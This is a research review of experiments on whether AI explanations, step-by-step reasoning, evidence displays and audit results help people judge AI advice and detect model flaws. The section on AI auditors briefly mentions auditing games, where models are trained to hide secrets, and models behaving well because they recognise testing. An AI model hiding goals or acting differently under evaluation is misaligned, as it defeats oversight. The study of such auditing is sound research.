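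### Another kind of difficulty

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found nearly the opposite of the maze results, in which explanations were most useful for hard decisions. Their 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist, the same kind of task as in the study of long series of trials. Everyone saw a model's prediction above the text. About half also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for and against it.

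The researchers chose 14 biographies that the model got wrong and on which most people in a small pre-study had disagreed with it. Each participant judged most of the 14 unaided and the other five with the model's help. The unaided answers supplied a measure of difficulty. For each biography, let *a* be the share of people who chose the most popular answer. With five options, *a* can't be lower than 0.2, so

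difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8

which is 0 when everybody agrees and 1 when people might as well be guessing. The 14 biographies ranged from 0.1, where 92% of people gave the same answer, to 0.66, where about 47% did. The score measures how torn people are, not how often they are right. A biography that misleads nearly everyone in the same way counts as easy.

People accepted more wrong predictions on harder biographies. On easy ones, people who saw highlights accepted fewer wrong predictions than those who didn't, and chose the right profession more often. This benefit shrank as the biographies got harder and disappeared on the hardest, where people with highlights accepted slightly more wrong predictions than people without them.

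There is moderately good evidence that highlights help less on harder biographies, but only weak evidence that they do harm. The effect of highlights on acceptance changed significantly with difficulty (p = 0.039), but their effect on accuracy did not (p = 0.118), and accuracy on the hardest biographies was almost the same in both groups. Zhang and colleagues claim only that explanations "might even increase overreliance" on the most difficult decisions.

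With or without the highlights, people shown the model's wrong answer chose it more often than people who worked unaided, at every level of difficulty. The analysis covered only wrong predictions, so the highlights may also have made people warier of right ones.

### Can both results be true?

Both results can be true because difficulty means something different in each experiment. A large maze is hard because it takes a long time, but it has one definite answer that anybody can find with enough patience. A difficult biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but more than one answer looks plausible, and rereading it may not help. Zhang and colleagues point out this difference and compare their task to reading medical images, where some diagnoses are less clear than others even though the images are equally complex.

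The explanations also differ in how easily a reader can use them to check the answer. She can confirm a route through a maze by following it, which takes much less time than solving the maze. Highlighted words show only what influenced the model. Suppose the model predicts "physician" and highlights "patients" and "clinic". To judge whether those words indicate a physician rather than a psychologist, the reader has to work out what the person does, which was the original task. If she already has a clear answer, she can see that the model relied on the wrong words, but if she is unsure, she has nothing to check the model against, and the highlights may sway her towards its answer.

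This suggests that explanations help people catch errors when checking the explanation is easier than making the decision from scratch. Harder mazes took much more work to solve, but following a line through them stayed fairly easy, so the advantage grew. With the biographies, checking probably became harder as the decision did.

The cost-benefit account predicts that explanations will make little difference when people can easily decide for themselves, as in the easy mazes. Zhang and colleagues also expected no effect on easy decisions, but they found a benefit, which doesn't fit the account. Perhaps their participants accepted more of the AI's mistakes to begin with. Vasconcelos and colleagues kept only easy mazes that every pilot participant solved alone, so people probably accepted few wrong exits even without an explanation. People reading an easy biography did accept some of the model's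 mistakes, perhaps because they skimmed the text, and an oddly highlighted word may have made them look again. Neither experiment tested these possibilities.

Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin whose results agree with those from the biographies. Explanations that showed each input's contribution helped people rely on an AI more appropriately in a task they knew a lot about, but not in one they knew less about.

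Lending is more like the biographies than the mazes. When a model attributes +0.33 of an applicant's risk to the size of the loan, the loan officer can't use that figure to prove that the applicant will default, because nobody knows yet whether he will. This kind of explanation helps her catch wrong inputs more than wrong judgements. For example, if the explanation gives a lot of weight to an income of $9,200 and the payslip in the file shows $92,000, she can easily see the error without a theory of credit risk.

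Zhang and colleagues suggest using such explanations for easy, high-volume decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation, where a supervisor has to spot the occasional obvious mistake. This is a modest role, since most people who want explainable AI have harder decisions in mind.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

In one experiment, explanations helped radiologists with the hard task of diagnosing scans. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 American radiologists with an average of almost 14 years' experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short written history and one or two scans, typing the diagnosis rather than choosing from a list. One group worked without AI. The other three saw advice from GPT-4. One of these groups got a short answer, another a ranked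 list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, and the third a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer (0.3 to 14.2). Radiologists who saw the short answer or the ranked list were not significantly more accurate than those without AI.

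This is a large effect among specialists. But the short answers could include a brief rationale and averaged 63 words, while the step-by-step versions averaged 189. The experiment was therefore closer to comparing a long explanation with a brief one than to comparing an explanation with none.

The advice itself also differed, because asking a language model to reason in steps can change its answer. GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned in steps and 75% when it answered briefly, a difference of one case in 20. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses about nine times in ten, so this one case could account for a good part of the 7.2 points.

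Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. When they controlled for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right, the step-by-step group still did better than the short-answer group (p = 0.016). They also looked at only the cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in all three formats. Accuracy on those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the short answer, and the reasoning had no significant effect. The percentages and group sizes imply that only eight cases qualified, and radiologists without AI already got 78% of these right, so there was little room to improve. After adjustment for the radiologists' experience and similar characteristics, the step-by-step group's overall advantage over the short-answer group was also no longer significant at the usual level (p = 0.08).

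Even if the whole gain came from the reasoning, it isn't obvious that radiologists got better at catching errors. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that they did, but how often radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis as their own suggests a different conclusion. The ranges in the table cover both cases where the explanation was sound and cases where it was faulty.

| Format | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
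|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning rejected far more wrong diagnoses than those shown the ranked list, but no more than those shown the short answer. They accepted right diagnoses more often than the short-answer group. In the accounting formula, *C* was therefore higher than for the short answer, and *W* was probably about the same.

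That is still a good result, because these radiologists seem to have followed right advice more often without also following wrong advice more often, whereas the medical students who read GPT-4o's rationales moved towards right and wrong advice alike. The evidence about wrong advice is thin, though, because the step-by-step version was wrong on only four cases. The other formats were wrong on partly different cases, so some of the wrong diagnoses may have been easier to reject.

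### Why other physicians did best without explanations

The primary care physicians in the dermatology experiment benefited most when they saw the prediction alone, though that difference could be due to chance. If both results are real, several differences between the experiments might explain them.

The radiologists also found many of the cases hard, but they were working in their own field and had the training to test each step in a chain of reasoning. The primary care physicians rarely identified the skin conditions unaided, so by Zhang and colleagues' reasoning, they had no reference to check the AI against. That can't fully explain the result, because people who can't check an explanation should accept too much, and these physicians accepted too little. They may have known enough to raise objections without being able to tell whether those objections mattered.

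The cases also gave them different things to check. Each radiology case came with a written history, so a radiologist could easily confirm a step that rested on the patient's age or previous illness. Checking a description of a photograph takes more judgment, because the reader has to decide whether a border really is irregular and whether that is a bad sign.

Explanations also differ in whether the AI produces them along with its advice or they are written afterward. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 produced the reasoning and the diagnosis together, which made the diagnoses slightly better. In dermatology, a language model wrote a justification for a prediction that a separate image model had already made. A justification added this way can change what people do with the advice but can't improve the advice itself.

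Finally, the experiments compared explanations with different baselines, and an explanation looks better when the baseline display is poor. The dermatology prediction came with a confidence score, which may already have given physicians some idea of when to doubt it. The short answer shown to radiologists had no score.

Neither experiment varied these factors one at a time. The better advice and the different baselines deserve the most weight, because they could produce much of the pattern even if radiologists and primary care physicians used explanations in the same way.

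### Putting the evidence within reach

If people skip checking the AI's answers because it takes effort, designers can make checking easier by showing the material the AI used. Many AI search tools already link to their sources, but people seldom follow the links. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people opened at least one source only 22–28% of the time. Answers with sources still led to less overreliance, possibly because people judged the answers by the reputation of their sources.

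Warren and colleagues asked 208 people, none of them professional fact-checkers, to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, a single window showed an AI system's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened to reveal the documents behind the verdict. One group saw only this. A second group also read a justification of the verdict. A third read an explanation of why the system was certain or uncertain, for instance because the two documents contradicted each other.

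A large majority of participants named the evidence as their most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not they had an explanation. But those who had an explanation used the evidence less often, mainly when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. This is sensible if people can tell when an explanation is flawed, but in the experiment with planted errors they often missed what an explanation left out. People who don't notice an omission would have no reason to check the evidence.

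People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while people who trusted it less tended to use the evidence. So the people most likely to accept a mistake may be the least likely to look at the documents that would reveal it. However, people may also have come to trust the AI because they found its explanations helpful.

Warren and colleagues show that people want evidence and will use it when it is one click away. They couldn't test whether it reduces errors, because every participant could open the documents and there was no group without them for comparison. They also removed the names of the sources to stop people relying on reputation, but participants still tried to guess how reliable the sources were. In real use, the name would be one of the first things people looked at.

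In a trial run, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true, with no time limit. People often read the documents and ignored the AI, because the documents gave them enough evidence to do the task without it. Ignoring the AI is fine for catching errors, but an organisation that bought it to save reading time would save very little. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and set a limit of five minutes per claim.

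### Splitting the advice by source

An explanation can also show the separate judgements that went into a recommendation, so that people can see when those judgements conflict. The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with 240 people who judged whether asking prices were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict based on the photographs and the technical details. Half the participants also saw one verdict based only on the photographs and another based only on the details.

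The researchers hoped that a conflict between the two would warn people to look more closely. Instead, the split display made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted right advice 74.7% of the time rather than 69.8%, and overrode wrong advice 35.8% of the time rather than 41.9%. Because the AI was right on three-quarters of the cars, accuracy rose by about two points, but the increase was not statistically significant.

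The change came from the cars on which the two partial verdicts agreed. On those cars, people accepted more of the right advice (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the verdicts conflicted, the split display changed nothing. People treated agreement as confirmation, although the AI was, by design, right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they were not independent opinions.

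That selection makes the test hard, because it also meant that conflict between the verdicts was not a useful warning. In a real system, conflicting verdicts may well signal trouble. The paper suggests showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, to avoid the false reassurance. But participants didn't react to conflict when they saw it, so designers would probably also have to explain what it means.

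Making people generally more willing to overrule the AI would not have helped here. Participants overrode it on 30.5% of the cars, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those cases.

### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing functions* are designs that make it harder to accept advice without thinking. A system might make people wait before they see an explanation, or ask for their own answer before it shows the AI's. In the cost-benefit account, these designs increase the time or effort it takes to accept advice without checking it. A person who has already worked out an answer can also compare it with the AI's with very little extra effort.

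Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that make people think about a decision before they accept the AI's advice. According to a summary by Vasconcelos and colleagues, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong predictions, but also less likely to follow right ones. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chooses software by asking users what they prefer may pick a design that helps them less.

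Another drawback of asking people for their own judgement first is that it protects them from bad advice partly by making them less open to all advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy significantly if physicians saw them before forming their own hypotheses, but hardly at all if they saw them afterwards. This resistance to advice may be why the order made no difference to final accuracy in the dermatology experiment, despite signs that seeing the AI's answer first made some people more deferential.

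It also takes time. A doctor who must diagnose every patient before seeing the AI's answer does all the work she would do without the AI, and then has to compare its diagnosis with her own. That may be reasonable for a second opinion on a serious illness, but it makes less sense for a tool meant to get through a queue of routine scans.

### Offering several answers

Tim Miller has proposed a more radical design, which he calls evaluative AI. It gives people evidence for and against each possible answer but doesn't recommend one. Zhang and colleagues consider this promising for hard decisions, because people no longer have to judge whether the AI is right, which they often can't do.

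The ranked list in the radiology experiment comes close to this design. It gave reasons for and against five diagnoses, in the form doctors are trained to use, but radiologists followed its wrong first choices more than twice as often as they followed wrong short answers.

One case suggests why. A 59-year-old woman had been blind in her right eye for several years when the eye became inflamed and painful. Scans showed a mass behind it and tumours in her liver. She had a melanoma that had started in the eye and spread. The ranked list had five conditions, starting with a cancer that had spread from elsewhere in the body, and did not include melanoma. The step-by-step reasoning included the years of blindness as evidence that the disease had begun in the eye, and ended with the right diagnosis.

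Spitzer and colleagues think that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors choose from it and stop thinking of others. They cite older research in which people judging diagrams of possible faults easily overlooked what the diagrams omitted. But the list also labelled one diagnosis the best fit and another the least likely, so it was not a pure test of Miller's proposal. A fairer test would leave out the ranking and perhaps add a blank line for the doctor's own suggestion.

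## Do explanations help people judge the model itself?

Before any doctor or loan officer sees a model's advice, somebody has to decide whether the model is fit to give it. Explanations might be more useful for this decision than for judging individual cases, because the person making it has time to study many outputs and need not get any one case right. The human studies are only mildly encouraging. Explanations sometimes help people predict what a model will do, but they seldom help people find a fault they don't already suspect.

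### Predicting what a model will do

A model is simulatable if people can predict its outputs. To test whether explanations help, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, took each participant through four steps:

1. Study 16 examples, each with the right answer and the model's prediction.
2. Predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new examples.
3. Return to the 16 study examples, which now come with explanations.
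4. Predict the model's output for the same new examples again.

The score is the accuracy in step 4 minus the accuracy in step 2. Accuracy is how often a participant correctly predicts the model's answer, so someone who expects the model to misread a hostile review as praise is right if it does. Because the model is wrong on half of the new examples, a participant who gives the true answers instead will be only 50% accurate.

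In step 4, participants see no explanations of the examples they are predicting, because an explanation can reveal the answer. The usual LIME display, for instance, includes the model's predicted probability. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical explanation that only encodes the model's prediction. Participants who saw it during the test would get everything right without learning how the model works.

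Hase and Bansal also ran a *counterfactual* version, in which participants saw an input, the model's output and an edited input. They predicted the output for the edited input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. One original was the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model classed as positive. The edit changed "sucks" to "bothers". LIME attributed the positive output to "funny" and "moment", which were still in the edited review. This suggested that the output would stay positive, and it did. Among people who saw either LIME or an explanation based on similar examples, right answers rose from three in six to five in six.

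Another review called a film "bittersweet", and the edit replaced that word with "teary". The anchor explanation listed "bittersweet" as the only condition for the positive output, so it didn't apply to the edited review, and participants had no way to tell that the output would turn negative.

### What the early human studies found

Hase and Bansal tested five types of explanation on 32 undergraduates, using film reviews and income records. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11.3 points, and explanations based on similar examples raised it by 9.5 points in the counterfactual tests. No other result was statistically significant. The paper reports 20 such comparisons, and about one would be significant by chance alone. The round with explanations always came second, so some of the gain may come from studying the examples twice.

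Participants' ratings did little to identify the useful explanations. On the reviews, when someone rated an explanation one point higher on a seven-point scale, their chance of predicting correctly changed by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Displays that combined several explanations got some of the best ratings but did not clearly improve accuracy.

Colin and colleagues avoided order effects by showing each of their 1,150 participants only one kind of display. Participants studied images and a model's predictions, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted the model's output for new images without heatmaps. One model told huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow or grass. By the last session, people who had studied with the best heatmaps predicted its output correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had seen no heatmaps. Heatmaps also helped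 people learn how a model sorted leaves from two families, but they did not help with a model that often confused kit foxes and red foxes.

Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps failed to help people with the foxes because they show which part of an image a model uses, but not which feature of that part. A heatmap over a fox's ear doesn't show whether the model uses the ear's shape, size or colour. Snow is easier to recognise as the clue. Consistent with this, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, though this pattern rests on only three tasks. Heatmaps that scored as more faithful on the standard automated measures were not more useful to people.

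One group studied with random heatmaps, which were unrelated to the model. They predicted the wolf model slightly worse than people without heatmaps, and the leaf model slightly better. Random heatmaps had raised accuracy on the hotel reviews by making people follow an AI that was more accurate than they were, which can't happen when the task is to predict the AI.

### Finding a fault that nobody has announced

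People who can predict what a model will do may still not realise that something is wrong with it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend using a model that identifies dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some models were sound, and others relied on an irrelevant signal in the images. Half the participants knew that such signals were possible. The table gives the median ratings.

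| Display | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned people to reject the faulty model, and that only concept scores led warned people to do so. This slightly understates the explanations' effect. Without a warning, heatmaps and concept scores both lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company would be unlikely to cancel a launch because its reviewers were undecided.

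The researchers' computer tests on medical images suggest why a warning matters. Suppose an engineer receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays by looking for one hospital's tag. Heatmaps can highlight the tag only on X-rays that have it, and she has no reason to choose those X-rays unless she already suspects the tag. Concept scores have the same limitation because they measure how much the model depends on concepts that the user names. The heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not use it, so an engineer who saw it highlighted couldn't be sure that the model relied on it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general verdict and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown faults of this kind.

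The people who studied the wolf model had an easier job. The misleading background was easy to see, and they only had to predict what the model would do, not decide whether anything was wrong.

### Reading a language model's reasoning

Later researchers studied language models, which can generate written explanations of their own answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the before-and-after test to these explanations, with both people and language models making the predictions. Reasoning text seems to offer more than an explanation written afterwards, because the model produces it while working towards its answer. A reader might hope to see how each step led to the next.

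In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentences in a model's reasoning a later sentence depends on. They had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 school maths problems, then split the models' reasoning into sentences. To test for dependence, they deleted an earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the later sentence again. They switched off the randomness in the models' output so that only the deletion could make a difference. Another language model then rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. Levy and colleagues counted a score of 2 or less as dependence and 8 or more as independence, and left out the scores in between.

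The test had 50 multiple-choice questions based on the results. In each one, participants saw a marked target sentence and four marked earlier sentences, and had to pick the earlier sentence whose removal would change the target. Only one of the four was correct. As a hint, participants saw the start of the sentence that the model wrote after the deletion. All 80 participants had degrees and could earn bonuses for good scores.

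Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The best participant scored 48%. A scientific background, experience with AI and extra time on a question made no measurable difference. At least half of the participants chose the same answer on 25 of the 50 questions, but that answer was right on only 10 of those 25.

In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer among the four candidates is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model moved on to what it should find first. Another candidate repeats the details of the problem, including the 60 metres, and looks like the obvious source.

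The example also shows a weakness in the method. The original problem states the length of the sprints too, so the model could still write the target sentence after the repetition is deleted. Deleting one sentence at a time can therefore miss a sentence that the model used but didn't need. Some participants who chose the obvious source may have been right about where the information came from and wrong only about the effect of deleting it.

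The average also combines two very different results: participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen3's. The Qwen3 score is worse than chance, which suggests that plausible wrong answers drew people away from the right one. With about 25 questions per model, though, a few odd questions could account for much of the gap.

The study shows that people can't tell by reading which sentences in a model's reasoning affected what followed, at least on easy maths problems. Levy and colleagues did not measure whether the reasoning affected the final answers. If a language model's reasoning about a loan mentions that the applicant is 34 and ends in a rejection, an auditor can't tell from the text alone whether age mattered. To find out, she has to change the age and run the model again.

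### Language models in place of human participants

Human tests are slow and expensive, so researchers now often use a language model in place of human participants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, for example, uses a second model's success at prediction to estimate how useful explanations are to people.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that these substitutes can score well without using the explanations. The substitutes had to predict another model's answers on tasks such as sorting biographies by profession. As in Hase and Bansal's test, always giving the true answer would score 50%. Substitutes that were given only a description of the task scored above 70% on several datasets. They must have made many of the same mistakes as the model, probably because the same texts were hard for both. Explanations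 added little to their scores. In one comparison, describing the "dentist" category in terms of teeth and dentistry helped no more than describing it in terms of scholarship and professors.

Researchers can block this shortcut by renaming the categories "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on. But then an explanation can score well by revealing which class is which, whether the participant is a person or a machine. Poché and colleagues tried an explanation that did only that, and it beat all the other explanations of the same type.

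### Do interpretability tools help an AI auditor?

In other recent studies, the AI system is the auditor rather than a stand-in for a person. Researchers test whether it judges a model better with a tool for looking inside that model than without one. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to behaviour that nobody had planted in the model.

They collected responses from several language models, mostly to real users' prompts, and had an AI investigator look for surprising ones. The investigator then edited the prompt and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused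 it.

These experiments supplied test questions with known answers. A separate AI system, the predictor, received the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15 points.

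Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. One tool answers questions about the activations, another describes them in words, and the third lists the concepts they appear to represent. None of the tools helped. Karvonen and colleagues measured how often the predictor gave a higher probability to a true claim than to a false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the tools changed this rate by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points across all settings, and every difference was within the margin of error. Several of the researchers had helped develop these tools, which makes the negative result more credible.

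The same kinds of tools had helped in *auditing games*, in which researchers train a model to hide a habit or a secret and an auditor tries to uncover it. Karvonen and colleagues think that such training leaves obvious traces. If a model is hiding a secret word, for example, the word may show up in its activations even if it appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural mistake, by contrast, is usually a feature of the prompt, which the predictor can already read. The predictor needs evidence of whether that feature caused the mistake, and the tools' output hardly ever showed this. Among the edits that did change the behaviour, the output of the tool that writes descriptions included the causal link for only 0.6%.

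The predictor was not allowed to edit the prompt, since that would have given it the answer. A real auditor would edit the prompt and see how the model responded. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat their test as a stand-in for questions that no such experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. Failure on the easier questions suggests, but does not prove, that the predictor would also fail on these harder ones.

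### An AI auditor that can run experiments

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) let GPT-6 Astra submit any imaginary patient to a model and read the prediction, but not see inside the model. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. Some copies underestimated the risk for one group of patients, by enough to turn a 50% risk into 27%. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or had an implausible jump in risk at some age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times, without knowing which had flaws.

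GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%. The three audits of each model always gave the same result, so in effect it found 23 of 24 flaws. The one it missed was the smallest of the reversals. A program written to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the three kinds, so the study doesn't show how well it would find a flaw of an unexpected kind.

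GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang were able to check 1,089 reported problems, and 60% failed a test that the researchers had set in advance. Most of those that failed were real but small, or affected only some patients, but 15% of the 1,089 did not appear in the model at all. Audits of sound models listed 17 problems on average, compared with 10 for flawed models.

The order of the list helps when a model has a serious flaw. In 68 of the 69 successful audits, the planted flaw came first. But 21 of the 24 audits of sound models also listed a problem first. In 6 of these, that problem passed the test, and in 11, Liu and Yang could not find it in the model.

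Suppose a hospital audits 100 models in this way, 10 of them have a flaw as serious as the planted ones, and the hospital looks only at the first problem on each list. It would see the serious flaw in about 9 of the 10. It would also see a reported problem for about 79 of the other 90 models, but a later check would not find about 41 of those problems. If the hospital rejected every model with a reported problem, it would reject almost all 100. Liu and Yang recommend that a program check each claim against the model before a person reads it. This would remove many false alarms, but someone would still have to decide which of the remaining problems matter.

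Neither study of AI auditors tested how well people judge a model after reading the auditor's report. Even if a tool makes an AI auditor more accurate, people may still draw the wrong conclusion from what it reports. Clinicians advised by the biased model, for example, did no better when explanations exposed its fault. GPT-6 Astra's most accurate descriptions of the stroke models would be even harder to use, because they were typically equations with well over 100 terms. A direct test would repeat Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with audit reports instead of heatmaps. People would read reports on sound and flawed models, and the researchers would count how often people chose to use a flawed model.

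## Do audit results change how people use a model?

Audit results can change how people use a model, but the change depends on how specific the result is. People who learn which kinds of case a model gets wrong can sometimes correct those errors. An overall accuracy figure changes how often people follow the model, but has much less effect once they see how the model performs. Certification labels raise people's reported trust in an AI system, but the label studies described here didn't test how people then used its advice.

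There is good reason to expect more from audit results than from explanations. An audit tests a model on many cases, so a loan officer can learn from it how often the model is right in each kind of case, which she wouldn't otherwise know. An explanation mostly helps her use information she already has.

### Errors on particular kinds of case

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested short statements about how a model performs on one type of case, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". Developers can use such statements to warn users about a known weakness when they lack the training data to fix it or when a fix might break something else.

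The experiment had 225 participants, recruited online, and was the source of Vaccaro and colleagues' hotel-review and bird examples. Some participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, some sorted satellite photographs into ten categories, and others identified ten species of bird. In each task, one group worked without AI, another saw a simulated AI's answers, and a third saw the same answers with descriptions of the AI's weaknesses.

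Each participant judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, but on only 3 of the 10 in its two weak spots. For reviews, the weak spots were texts of under 50 words and texts with more than three exclamation marks. For satellite photographs, the AI confused clouds with glaciers and meadows with golf courses. For birds, it confused two species of wren and two of woodpecker. The description of the weak spot appeared beside each of those ten cases, so people didn't have to remember it.

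| Task | Gain over no AI, with descriptions (95% interval) | Effect of descriptions on the weak spots |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | about 14 points (6 to 22) | no clear difference |
| Satellite photographs | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Birds | about 8 points (0 to 16) | better than AI alone on woodpeckers |

The gains in the table include the benefit of the AI's answers. Comparing the two groups with AI isolates the effect of the descriptions, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any task. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that descriptions can significantly improve decisions, but for overall accuracy this conclusion relies on the comparison with the group that had no AI. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement from the descriptions.

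The woodpecker task provides the clearest evidence that people can use a warning to override an AI. People could tell the two species apart without help, but did worse when they saw the AI's answers. Those who also saw the warning did significantly better than those who saw only the answers, because it gave them a reason to use what they already knew.

The other tasks each lacked one of these conditions. People sorted about 90% of the satellite photographs correctly without help, and they noticed the AI's mistakes without a warning. They had little idea which reviews were fake, so knowing that the AI was probably wrong didn't give them confidence in another answer.

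Participants could have used the warnings about reviews by reversing the AI's answer on the flagged ones. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A participant who reversed the AI's answer on the ten flagged reviews and accepted it on the rest would have got 7 + 19 = 26 of 30 right, or 87%, without reading any of them. Following the AI every time would have given 73%, and participants with descriptions scored lower than 73%. An audit result can contain enough information to improve a decision and still leave people unsure how to use it. Telling participants that the opposite answer is usually right for reviews this short might have worked better, though the experiment didn't test such advice.

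Cabrera and colleagues also found signs that descriptions made people rely more on the AI where it was strong. Compared with people without AI, accuracy on the 20 ordinary reviews was about 13.5 points higher for people who saw only the AI's answers and about 20.5 points higher for those who also saw descriptions on other reviews. Knowing where the errors are may make the remaining answers seem safer. They call this increased reliance the more consistent of the two effects, but they report no significant difference between the two AI groups on these reviews, so the evidence is only suggestive.

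If this effect is real, it works well only when the list of weaknesses is fairly complete. In the experiment, the AI was right on 95% of the cases without a warning. If an auditor had missed another weakness, people might have accepted the AI's errors there more readily because no warning appeared beside them.

Participants gave similar ratings of how helpful the AI was, how much they trusted it and whether they would use it again, with or without descriptions. A company that only surveyed its users could have missed the improvement on woodpeckers.

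The experiment's design also favoured the descriptions. Cabrera and colleagues told everyone who had AI help that the AI was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 73% of the cases they saw. Only the group given descriptions got a hint that it was less accurate than stated. A third of the cases came from the AI's weak spots, probably a larger share than most users would meet.

People may need practice to benefit from descriptions. In the review task, people who saw them started no more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answers, but their accuracy rose by about 0.6 points with each case, or roughly 18 points over the session. In the bird task, accuracy among those who saw descriptions rose by about half as much. Cabrera and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the result needs a separate test.

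Another approach is to teach people about a model before they use it. Cabrera and colleagues describe a method by Hussein Mozannar, Arvind Satyanarayan and David Sontag that does this with example cases chosen from around the model's failures. Such training can cover weaknesses that developers haven't identified or put into words. But people must later recognise similar cases by themselves, whereas the woodpecker warning appeared when they needed it.

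### One figure for the whole model

Users often get a single accuracy figure instead of a list of weaknesses. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) describes three experiments, with almost 3,800 people in total, on how much this figure matters. Participants read about someone at a speed-dating event, including how that person had rated a date, and predicted whether the person would want to meet the date again. They then saw a model's prediction and could revise their own. After 20 cases, they saw how many they and the model had each got right, before doing 20 more.

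In the main experiment, Yin and colleagues told different groups that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and gave another group no figure. These statements were true because the researchers had built four models with those scores. They selected cases on which all four models made the same predictions, so everyone saw the same advice and any difference between the groups came from the stated accuracy.

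At first, people told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than people told 60% or 70%, or given no figure. Everyone then saw that the model had got 80% of the first 20 cases right. The table shows what percentage of the variation between participants was explained by stated accuracy before and after they saw this score.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
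| Switch fraction | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Agreement rate | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Stated trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

After people saw the model's score, its stated accuracy lost about four-fifths of its influence, even though the stated figure still appeared with every prediction. Practice may explain some of this drop, because no group continued without seeing the score. But in another of the experiments, the researchers varied the score (55%, 80% or 100%) and then gave everyone the same advice. People followed the model more when its score had been higher, whatever accuracy the researchers had stated beforehand.

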